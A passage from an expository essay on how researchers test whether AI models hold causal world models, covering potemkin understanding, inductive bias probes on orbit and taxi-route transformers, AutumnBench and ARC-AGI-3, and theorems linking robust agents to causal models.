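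Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people may have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly must have f*. An exam made of keystones is therefore a valid test of people. It is also valid for language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models may have, is the same as F_h. If models can misinterpret a concept in ways that people don't, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

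The barometer item shows how this could happen. The main wrong interpretation among people is that whatever predicts storms also causes them, and asking whether pushing the needle would bring a storm exposes it. A language model might instead have learned to answer no whenever barometers and storms appear together, because the barometer is a stock example in writing about causation. It would then pass the needle question. To catch this, the tester needs the same causal structure in an unfamiliar setting. For example, suppose visitors make a dog bark and also make its owner turn on the hall light. The tester could ask whether the light will come on if a recording makes the dog bark.

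To measure how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions served as keystones, and 94.2% were correct. The models then had to use each concept they had correctly defined.

| Task | Failure rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | A little over a quarter of the answers were wrong |
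| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% were wrong |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% were wrong |

The first figure is higher than the raw error rate because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for tasks with two possible answers, so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

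Geng and colleagues found a similar gap in causal judgments. Llama 3.3 70B identified the flaw in 91.2% of 1,000 cases with a causal flaw, but in more than half of the cases where it did so, its final answer did not reflect the flaw. For example, it could label a claim as confounded and still endorse it.

One objection to using definitions as keystones is that people can also recite them without understanding. Students who cram for a logic exam may be able to state a theorem but not apply it. If so, definitions are weak keystones even for people, and the failure rates show only that defining a concept and using it are separate skills. The seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also older than the best scorers in the CLadder audit, so current models may fail less often.

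The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, and CLadder gives a clear example. The random forest correctly answered 99% of the questions about effects on the treated but did no better than chance on counterfactual questions involving no randomness, which most people would find much easier. No student has that combination of strengths and weaknesses, so an examiner who had only marked students' work would not think to test for it.

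## Testing whether a learned rule carries over to changed conditions

The wording of a question can reveal its answer, as it often did in CLadder. Some tests avoid this by using no written questions. The tester trains a network on one task in a domain with a known law, such as planetary motion, then changes the task or the conditions and studies the errors. A network that has learned the law should need little new data to adapt. If it has learned something narrower, its errors should show what that is.

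### The inductive bias probe

Any learner has to guess beyond its data, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess in some ways rather than others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this tendency, called an inductive bias probe. The test uses only a network's answers, not its internal activity.

Their simplest domain is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and on each move it goes left, goes right or stays in place. The true state is its current position. The test has six steps.

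1. Train a network to predict the next move in many random walks.
2. Invent a new task whose answer depends only on the true state, by flipping a coin to label each position 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples.
4. Have the copy label walks that it has not seen.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
6. Compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of walks.

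The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so any one copy should give them the same label. Walks that end at different positions should often get different labels. The probe therefore has two scores, which start from these probabilities:

- respecting state: P(same label | same state)
- distinguishing state: P(different labels | different states)

Vafa and colleagues measure whether the network gives the same label to walks that reach the same state, and whether it distinguishes walks that reach different states. They rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that labelled every walk 0 would do perfectly on the first measure without distinguishing any states. The probe doesn't score individual labels as right or wrong, because 100 examples may not determine the label of every state.

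They also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which the true state is the position of all the pieces. They tested several kinds of network, including the transformer, the kind behind today's language models. The LSTM and Mamba-2 in the table below update a running summary at each step.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
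|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without step 1 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

After step 1, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello. The probe scores were much lower. In Othello, the transformer trained on millions of games was no better at respecting state than a network not trained on any games, and it was worse at distinguishing states.

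The networks tended to treat two boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares but still got the legal moves right, so it had learned enough of the board for the task it was originally trained on.

Training on Othello games still helped the transformer with a new task. In predicting which player had more pieces on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for a transformer that started from nothing. So it had learned something useful about the board, even though its guesses from 100 examples didn't follow the board closely.

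### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received only the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

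F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

A network that uses Newton's law of gravitation to predict orbits should learn to output the force with little extra training. Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned their network on 1% of the forces in our solar system, and it predicted the other forces poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Describing what the network had learned about force would require a new formula for each sample, so the description length would grow with the data.

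As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple predictor the true masses, distances and velocities, and the same search then found Newton's law in all five samples. The search therefore works, but the control task was easier because the transformer saw only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the path alone doesn't reveal the force on it. They allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, each of which visibly moves the other. The search still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

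### Ellipses or forces

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse to its orbit, decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had not learned Newton's explanation, and made three changes to the training.

The first change was to use coordinates as ordinary numbers. The 2025 experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of position from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, and a network that represents positions imprecisely will struggle to compute distances.

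The first change had a side effect, because when a network predicts plain numbers and feeds its predictions back in as input, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from small errors.

These two changes produced a network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues showed this with linear probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. When the network could see the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the ellipse's size and shape with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

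The third change limited the network's input to the last two positions. The results reversed, with the probes now recovering the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9.

Two positions matter because Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration. To find where the planet goes next, one needs to know where it is and how fast it is moving, and two successive positions give both. For a short time step Δt,

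next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The network needs a long stretch of orbit to fit a curve, which 100 positions provide but two do not. The networks with long contexts predicted future positions more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. A tester who chose between the networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses. This is why Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model, by which they mean a model that captures the mechanism behind the data.

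An ellipse describes a planet's orbit compactly, but it fails under an intervention such as a collision that knocks the planet onto a new path. Two positions after the collision are enough to apply the force law, whereas a fit to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models will do better in situations unlike the training data.

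Their paper shows that a transformer can come to represent forces, so the failure in the 2025 study was not a limit of transformers as such. But it also confirms that accurate prediction doesn't by itself lead a network to the force law, since even the improved network learned ellipses until the researchers shortened its context. They chose a context of two because they already knew what kind of law they were looking for.

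That choice also depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where every planet orbits a body with the same gravitational pull. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' data ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. A network can't work out how strongly a star pulls from two positions, so it would need at least a third to predict the next one. The two-step recipe, as it stands, would not solve the original problem.

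The two papers also use different kinds of evidence. A linear probe can show that a network encodes the force, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network uses the force when it learns something new. Running the inductive bias probe on the two-step network would answer the 2025 study more directly.

### Taxi routes and detours

An earlier experiment kept the task the same but changed the conditions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, without showing them a map. Some learned from the shortest routes between two points and another from random walks. Given a new start and destination, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible.

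Nearly every turn the models produced was legal, but this is weak evidence that they had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without checking the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They therefore looked at pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations should be possible after both. The random-walks model scored 0.50 and the shortest-paths model 0.10, where 1 is perfect.

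The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walks model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not fit on the real ones. The map had streets that ran east but were labelled northwest, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether a good map with occasional errors would look just as bad, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

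Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, shortest-paths model | Valid routes, random-walks model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A driver with a correct map would score 100% however many turns were forced. The shortest-paths model performed poorly once even a small share of its turns were forced, while the random-walks model, which was trained on many more kinds of route, performed well until most were forced. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all the models' maps were incoherent.

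For the random-walks model, this conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with 99% accuracy, even on the long routes used to draw the impossible map. The model made mistakes when the signal for the current intersection became weak, sometimes choosing a turn that would have been legal at a different intersection.

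To test this explanation, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The map was therefore usable, although more than a quarter of those detour routes still failed. They then examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the test of matching continuations. In every pair, the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection, and the errors came later.

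These errors were most likely when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. The 2024 control added random errors to correct routes, which does not match that pattern well and may be why it made the model's map look worse than it was.

The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections from one and 17% from the other, compared with 99.6% from the random-walks model.

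### When the agent has to find the rules

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the data. An agent that can act in a domain can instead run its own experiments and collect evidence about interventions that observational data doesn't contain. Some recent tests measure how well agents do this.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a procedure called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment with no goal and no score, and may reset it as often as it likes. When it decides it is ready, it gets a task in a modified version of the environment. AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks in each:

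- filling in a hidden part of the final picture in a sequence, with six options to choose from;
- saying when one of the rules of the world changed;
- reaching a given arrangement of part of the grid.

People scored 90.2% overall. The best of the five models in the main experiment, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested later, scored 39.9%. Opus 4.6 did best at reaching arrangements (55.8%) and worst at noticing a changed rule (19.8%). Detecting a change depends most directly on a model of the old rules, because the agent has to notice that the world no longer follows them.

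The human score of 90.2% is somewhat higher than a typical person would get. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile, roughly the fourth-best score of the twenty, to exclude people who were not trying. Each AI model had one attempt. The paper does give other reasons to think that people learned the rules better than the models did.

People and the models explored differently. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model in the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. In a world without chance, repeating a sequence with one action changed shows exactly what would have happened if that action had been different. An agent can hardly learn a rule it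 has never seen in operation, and people triggered 92.5% of the rules in each world while exploring, compared with between 69% and 83% for the models.

ARC-AGI-3 combines exploring and solving. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a set of small games with no instructions, in which the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

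level score = (human actions / player's actions)².

For example, a player who takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and players get nothing for a level they don't finish.

When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, in *Claude Opus 5*, the Foundation reported 30.16% for that model. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported two scores for Astra, each from a different harness (the software that passes information between the game and the model). Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness, which the Foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

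High scores of this kind are fairly good evidence that a system can predict what its actions will do, because random play almost never wins a level after the first, and trying everything takes too many actions for a high score. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier preview with looser scoring, which ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, enough for a systematic search to succeed without understanding in many small worlds.

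But the score doesn't show what kind of model the system has. It doesn't limit the system's reasoning between moves or measure whether its model of the rules is compact. The system also needs to learn only the rules that matter for winning, and nobody changes them afterwards to test whether it notices. Different failures can also produce the same score. A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by playing most levels about as well as people and failing the last one, which in a five-level game is worth a third of the score.

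Familiarity with the format may also help. The Foundation keeps most of its games private and makes them different from the public ones, but developers can train on thousands of similar games they generate. The Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. In one of them, Gemini 3 used the test's code for colours in its reasoning without being given it.

Between the two September scores, Astra gained 37 points with the same weights when different software managed its context. At least some of its failures with the Standard harness therefore had a cause other than an inability to learn the rules, such as losing track of what it had already found out. A claim based on the 99.9% score should name the harness as part of the system.

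Harnesses can also contain the answer. Before the release, the Foundation tested a harness that researchers had built while looking at a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In that case, much of the understanding probably belonged to the people who built the harness.

### How far to change the conditions

Testing several sizes of change shows where each model starts to fail. A shortcut may still work if the change is too small, and every model does badly if it is too large. At a detour rate of 0%, the two taxi models in the table look equally good, and at 75% even a model with an accurate map makes many mistakes. The 10% and 50% rows separate the taxi models better than either extreme.

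A large change also tends to alter several things at once. The taxi's training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, but on the routes used to draw the map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart. Forced detours also made rides longer and took the taxi away from its goal. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the opening routes the same and only moved the destination farther away, the score for matching continuations fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model almost always had the right intersection. A tester interested in detours should therefore compare rides that include them with undisturbed rides of the same length.

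The change should also stay within the domain that the claim covers. EQUATION fails if the room is filled with water, but this is a fair objection only if someone claimed that EQUATION understands falling in water.

### A missing rule or a failure to apply it

One way to tell these apart is to supply the rule. If the errors disappear, the system probably lacked the rule. If they remain, the system has trouble using rules. Warrier and colleagues built an agent with full access to the rules of each AutumnBench world, and it still did worse than people on all three tasks. So a low score on AutumnBench doesn't prove that an agent failed to learn the rules.

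In a small version of the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten of the 450 forces on it, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the rest were poor. These models can state Newton's law of gravitation, and with the masses fixed, one known force and its distance would have been enough to calculate all the others. They apparently failed to see that the law applied. A hint may be enough to correct this, and rerunning the test with the numbers labelled as forces would show how much of the failure came from the missing label.

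The pattern of errors can also help show whether a model learned a wrong rule or failed to apply a good one. A wrong rule should give the same wrong answer whenever it applies, including in easy cases, while failures to apply a good rule should become more common as the task gets longer or less familiar. This test isn't perfect, because a lookup table also does worse on unfamiliar cases. When behaviour doesn't settle the question, looking inside the network can help, as it did with the taxi models.

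Both kinds of failure are equally bad for someone who only needs a reliable route, but they require different repairs. The shortest-paths model needed more varied routes to learn the map, whereas the random-walks model had already learned the map and needed a better way to track its position.

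## What robust behaviour proves about an internal causal model

The transfer tests give results about particular networks, but two other arguments are more general. The first is that a system that only learns from data, such as a language model trained on text, cannot acquire the causal knowledge it would need to pass the tests. The second is that an agent that keeps making good decisions however its surroundings change must already have a causal model. Each argument rests on a theorem, and people often conclude more than the theorem proves.

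### The case against learning causes from data

Pearl argued in 2018 that machine learning could not rise above association, the bottom level of his hierarchy. A network adjusts its parameters until it does well on its data, and he thought it made no difference how its designers defined "well". Some defenders of deep learning had objected that their methods do more than fit curves because they also try to avoid overfitting, or matching accidents of the training data. Pearl replied that a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data without referring to anything outside them.

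One of his examples is a shop owner who is considering doubling a price. The sales records show what customers did when the price rose before, but those rises happened under particular circumstances, such as a shortage. Unless the same circumstances return, the records do not show what customers would do if the owner simply doubled the price.

The causal hierarchy theorem supports Pearl when the data come from observing a domain without intervening in it. The theorem does not cover every kind of data, and language models are trained on an unusual kind.

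### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) try to explain how language models can answer some causal questions correctly without being causal. They point out that a person can learn that air gets colder with altitude either by collecting readings from many mountains and inferring the cause, or by reading the conclusion in an encyclopedia.

They make this precise with a well-known correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, three fair coins determine both quantities, and the third coin represents wealth. Chocolate consumption is high if the first and third coins land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the second and third do. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, compared with half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate. If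 a government made everyone eat more chocolate, the probability of many laureates would stay at a quarter.

Another model has a single variable, whose value is the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates. Anyone who observes this variable learns that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and can conclude without an experiment that the answer is a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call a model "meta" with respect to another if observations of the first answer questions about interventions in the second. An encyclopedia contains many observations of this kind.

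"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training text and giving that answer minimised the training error. On this view, the model recites causal knowledge like a parrot. The paper concedes that proving this would require finding the meta models behind the training text, which is close to impossible, so its experiments test only how often language models answer correctly.

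One of their results doesn't fit the conjecture well. GPT-4 correctly answered all six of their questions about causal chains between invented things with names such as "Quab" and "Wahrg", and no training text can have stated how a quab affects a wahrg. The conjecture still holds if "fact" includes general rules, such as that a cause of a cause is itself a cause, but a system that applies such rules to new cases is no longer reciting. Six questions are a small test, though, and the larger test with nonsense words, CLadder, had shortcuts.

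### What text adds to the data

Zečević and colleagues describe text as a possible loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem. Text is observational in the sense that a language model in training does not intervene on the people who write it. But many of those people have intervened in the world and reported what happened. For example, "We held the needle down for a month and the weather did not change" is a report of an intervention on a barometer, even though the model only reads it.

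A short text can supply causal information that records lack. Someone who has records of barometer readings and storms but no causal graph cannot tell how pushing the needle would affect the chance of a storm. The sentence "moving the needle has no effect on the weather" removes the arrow from needle to weather, and the probability of a storm after a push can then be calculated from the records as 0.31. Text also contains counterfactuals, such as a coroner's statement that a patient would have lived with earlier treatment. Nobody observed that outcome, so the statement depends on the coroner's own causal model and is only as good as that model's assumptions.

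Pearl's argument therefore does not show that a system trained only on text must fail, but it does imply that the text has to supply causal knowledge. Thousands of authors have written about barometers, but perhaps nobody has written about a particular factory's new production line. A language model given only that line's records still faces the problem Pearl described. Text also contains false causal claims, which a model may learn along with the true ones.

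Zečević and colleagues also suggest that by "understanding" people mean learning from physical measurements, which reading the article does not involve. The causal-model criterion does not require any particular history, so a model learned from an article can satisfy it. Most people who know how altitude and temperature are related also learned it from someone else.

Passive data can even teach a system how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert that first experimented and then used its findings to reach a goal. Once the agents could act for themselves, they also experimented, and they found and used causal links absent from the training data. Language models trained only to predict text could also extend such strategies to new cases when given a few worked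 examples with explanations.

The expert's records contain interventions, even though the learner carried out none of them. The learner can rely on these records only if it can observe whatever the expert based its choices on. In the earlier drug example, a system trained on the records without access to the symptom that guided the physicians would predict that a harmful drug saves lives.

More recent work does not always isolate passive learning. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) had a small language model propose experiments, and they argue that its training text had given it prior causal knowledge. On a five-variable system, their method estimated the mechanisms with a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian method. But they supplied the causal graph and kept training the model on comparisons between its own proposed interventions, so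 the gain is weak evidence about what text alone can teach.

### From good decisions to a causal model

Pearl claimed in 2018 that a system needs a causal model to cope with changed conditions, because it cannot tell from associations which mechanisms a change has affected. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim without assuming anything about how the agent works or how it learned.

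As Richens and Everitt point out, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 proves only that some best regulator of a system chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. A regulator that always does the same thing can meet that condition, so the theorem is weaker than its slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

Their own theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision. The environment is a set of variables with a causal graph and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The agent sees some of these variables, chooses an action and receives a payoff that depends on the action and the environment. Its regret is the average payoff of the best possible policy minus the average payoff of its own policy.

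The environment then changes through what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. Each one changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, reversing it or adding a fixed amount. Several can happen at once, and in a mixture they are chosen at random with stated probabilities. The agent knows which mixture applies but cannot practise under it. For example, a doctor may move to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment, and has to make good decisions there from the first day. The theorem also covers agents that can adapt without being told about the change, because they could ignore the information if they were given it and adapt just as well.

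For almost all decision problems of this kind, the best actions under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff directly or through what the agent sees. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its actions determine these probabilities with errors that grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

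### Reading a probability from a change of mind

The proof involves varying the mixture and finding where the agent's preferred action changes. For example, suppose a sailor decides each morning whether to sail or stay in port. Sailing earns 10 points on a calm day and loses 10 in a storm, while staying earns nothing, so she should sail whenever the probability of a storm is below one half. The weather follows the graph barometer ← pressure → storm, with the same probabilities as before.

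A tester wants to find out from her choices alone what she expects when someone pushes the needle down. He covers the barometer and tells her that one of two things will happen. With probability q, someone will force the needle down and leave the weather alone. Otherwise, there will certainly be a storm. If she has the right model, the probability of a storm is

0.31q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.69q.

This equals one half when q = 0.5/0.69 = 0.725. She sails only if q is above that value. The tester sees only her decision change at 0.725, but he can work backwards from that to get 1 − 0.5/0.725 = 0.31.

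A sailor who confuses forcing the needle down with seeing it fall would expect a storm with probability 0.656. She would stay in port at every value of q, and on days when someone had forced the needle down she would give up 3.8 points on average.

The same method gives the other storm probabilities. When the first intervention makes a storm more likely than not, the tester uses guaranteed calm as the alternative, so that her choice still changes at some point.

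| With probability q | Otherwise | Choice flips at q = | Probability of a storm under the first intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| needle forced down | certain storm | 0.725 | 0.31 |
| needle held up | certain storm | 0.725 | 0.31 |
| pressure set low | certain calm | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| pressure set high | certain storm | 0.556 | 0.1 |

Pressure affects storms, but the needle doesn't. The tester can now calculate the probability of low pressure, p, from 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, which gives p = 0.3.

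To learn how well the barometer works, the tester uncovers it. With probability q he sets the pressure low and prevents any storm; otherwise he forces the needle down and causes a storm. When the sailor sees a fallen needle, the calm case has weight 0.9q and the stormy case 1 − q, so her choice flips at q = 0.526. At that point (1 − q)/q gives 0.9, the probability that the needle falls when the pressure is low. Repeating this with high pressure gives 0.1. The tester has now recovered all five numbers in the causal model from the sailor's decisions about the boat.

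Real agents make mistakes, so suppose the sailor's regret can be as much as 1 point. Her choice can then switch anywhere between q = 0.652 and q = 0.797, and the tester can only tell that the storm probability is between 0.23 and 0.37. With a limit of 0.1 points, the tester can narrow the storm probability to between 0.303 and 0.317. If pushing the needle raised the chance of a storm by two percentage points, a sailor with the 1-point limit could ignore that effect without exceeding her limit.

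### What the theorem assumes

The tester has to know the payoffs and which variables make up the environment. Those variables must include all common causes, although the agent need not see them. The best action must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing without learning anything. The theorem also requires that the agent's action does not affect the part of the environment that determines the payoff. This assumption holds for a forecaster or a sailor but not for a robot, whose every move changes its next situation. Richens and Everitt expect that this last assumption can be removed, but they have not proved it.

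"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases. For example, a variable might change how widely the payoff varies without changing its average. An agent that maximises the average payoff would then have no reason to act differently when the variable changes, so nobody could detect the variable from the agent's actions.

The recovered model contains probabilities but not the equations behind them, so it reaches only the second of Pearl's levels, intervention. The sailor's choices, like experiments, would not settle whether a storm that came under low pressure would also have come under high pressure. Anyone who counts counterfactual reasoning as part of understanding needs other evidence for it.

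The theorem also bears on systems trained only on text. A trained agent's policy comes from its training data, so if the data are compatible with two causal graphs that call for different actions, no training method can guarantee low regret under both. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt contains a hidden problem of causal discovery. A language model could therefore behave robustly across all these shifts only in a domain whose causal structure can be identified from its training text or from assumptions built into its training.

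### Changing the goal instead of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that do act on their environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The world model to recover is the full set of these probabilities.

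A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest list. The agent must succeed at every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine every P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice flips. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways over 100 presses, by getting at most r openings or by getting more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. When r is small, an ideal agent bets on more than r. It switches when r reaches 30, the median number of openings, so the tester can infer a probability of about 0.3.

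With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so for goals of depth 10,001, the error is even smaller, at most 0.02. If P = 0.01, however, the first agent's error may be as large as 0.015, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent knows a rare event, such as an accident, can happen at all.

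The bound gives no information when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. An agent that only has to reach a goal with its next action needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. If one button opens a door more often than another, the agent should press it whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. Even perfect performance on such goals therefore puts no useful limit on any single probability. A test of immediate choices cannot show that an agent has a world model in this sense, however many choices it includes.

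The recovered model also contains less causal information than the sailor's. It describes how each action affects the next state, but a state may consist of several variables, and the transition probabilities generally don't determine which variables cause which at a given moment. An agent could plan perfectly using the joint behaviour of pressure and barometer without representing which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

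### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For an agent that may act at random, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but only if δ is less than one half.

That limit exists because the two ways to meet each of the tester's goals are opposites, so one of them must happen. An agent that picks one by coin toss at the start and then pursues it well succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent. It meets the standard for δ = ½ without knowing anything about the door, so the tester can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

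The result for hidden states holds even if all the states look the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can do no better than wander at random until it happens to press the button in the right place. It only has to know which of the two outcomes is more likely, and it may achieve its goal without finding out.

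The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and every state looks the same to it, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

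He also makes the tester's task easier, at least with agents that do not act at random. The tester can offer a choice between two specific sequences instead of a goal with a vast number of acceptable outcomes. For example, an ideal agent might prefer to bet on three failures in a row to open the door over a single success, but prefer a single success to four failures in a row. Then p is below (1 − p)³ and above (1 − p)⁴, which places it between 0.276 and 0.318, close to the true value of 0.3. In general, the number of goals the method needs grows only in proportion to n.

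### How much a finite test can establish

The sailor's theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions. A variable with two values allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, reversing it, or setting it to either value. Three such variables allow 64 combinations, and 20 allow about a trillion. Mixtures of these combinations form a continuum, so a tester can try only some of them.

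If an agent does well under 1,000 randomly drawn shifts, the tester can be 95% confident that it does badly under fewer than 0.3% of the shifts she might have drawn. But the theorem requires the agent to do well under every shift. The tester also has no such assurance about kinds of change she did not think to include, and those may be the ones that matter.

However, the method can work even when the full condition is not met. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one small, randomly generated kind of world.

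A tester can also recover only part of the causal model. Each flip gives one probability, so she can choose the flips that matter for the claim she is judging. The needle question is a good choice because a sailor with the right model changes her mind at 0.725, while one who relies on the correlation never does. With a language model, the tester can pose the same decision in writing and vary q. If she wants to test the language model's own estimates of the storm probabilities, she should leave those probabilities out of the question, because otherwise she may only be testing its arithmetic.

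The theorem implies that an agent lacking some of the causal information will do badly under some shift. But an agent may also do badly because it plans poorly with information it has, as the AutumnBench agent did when given the full rules of each world, so failure alone doesn't show that the information is missing.

### The information could be in a table

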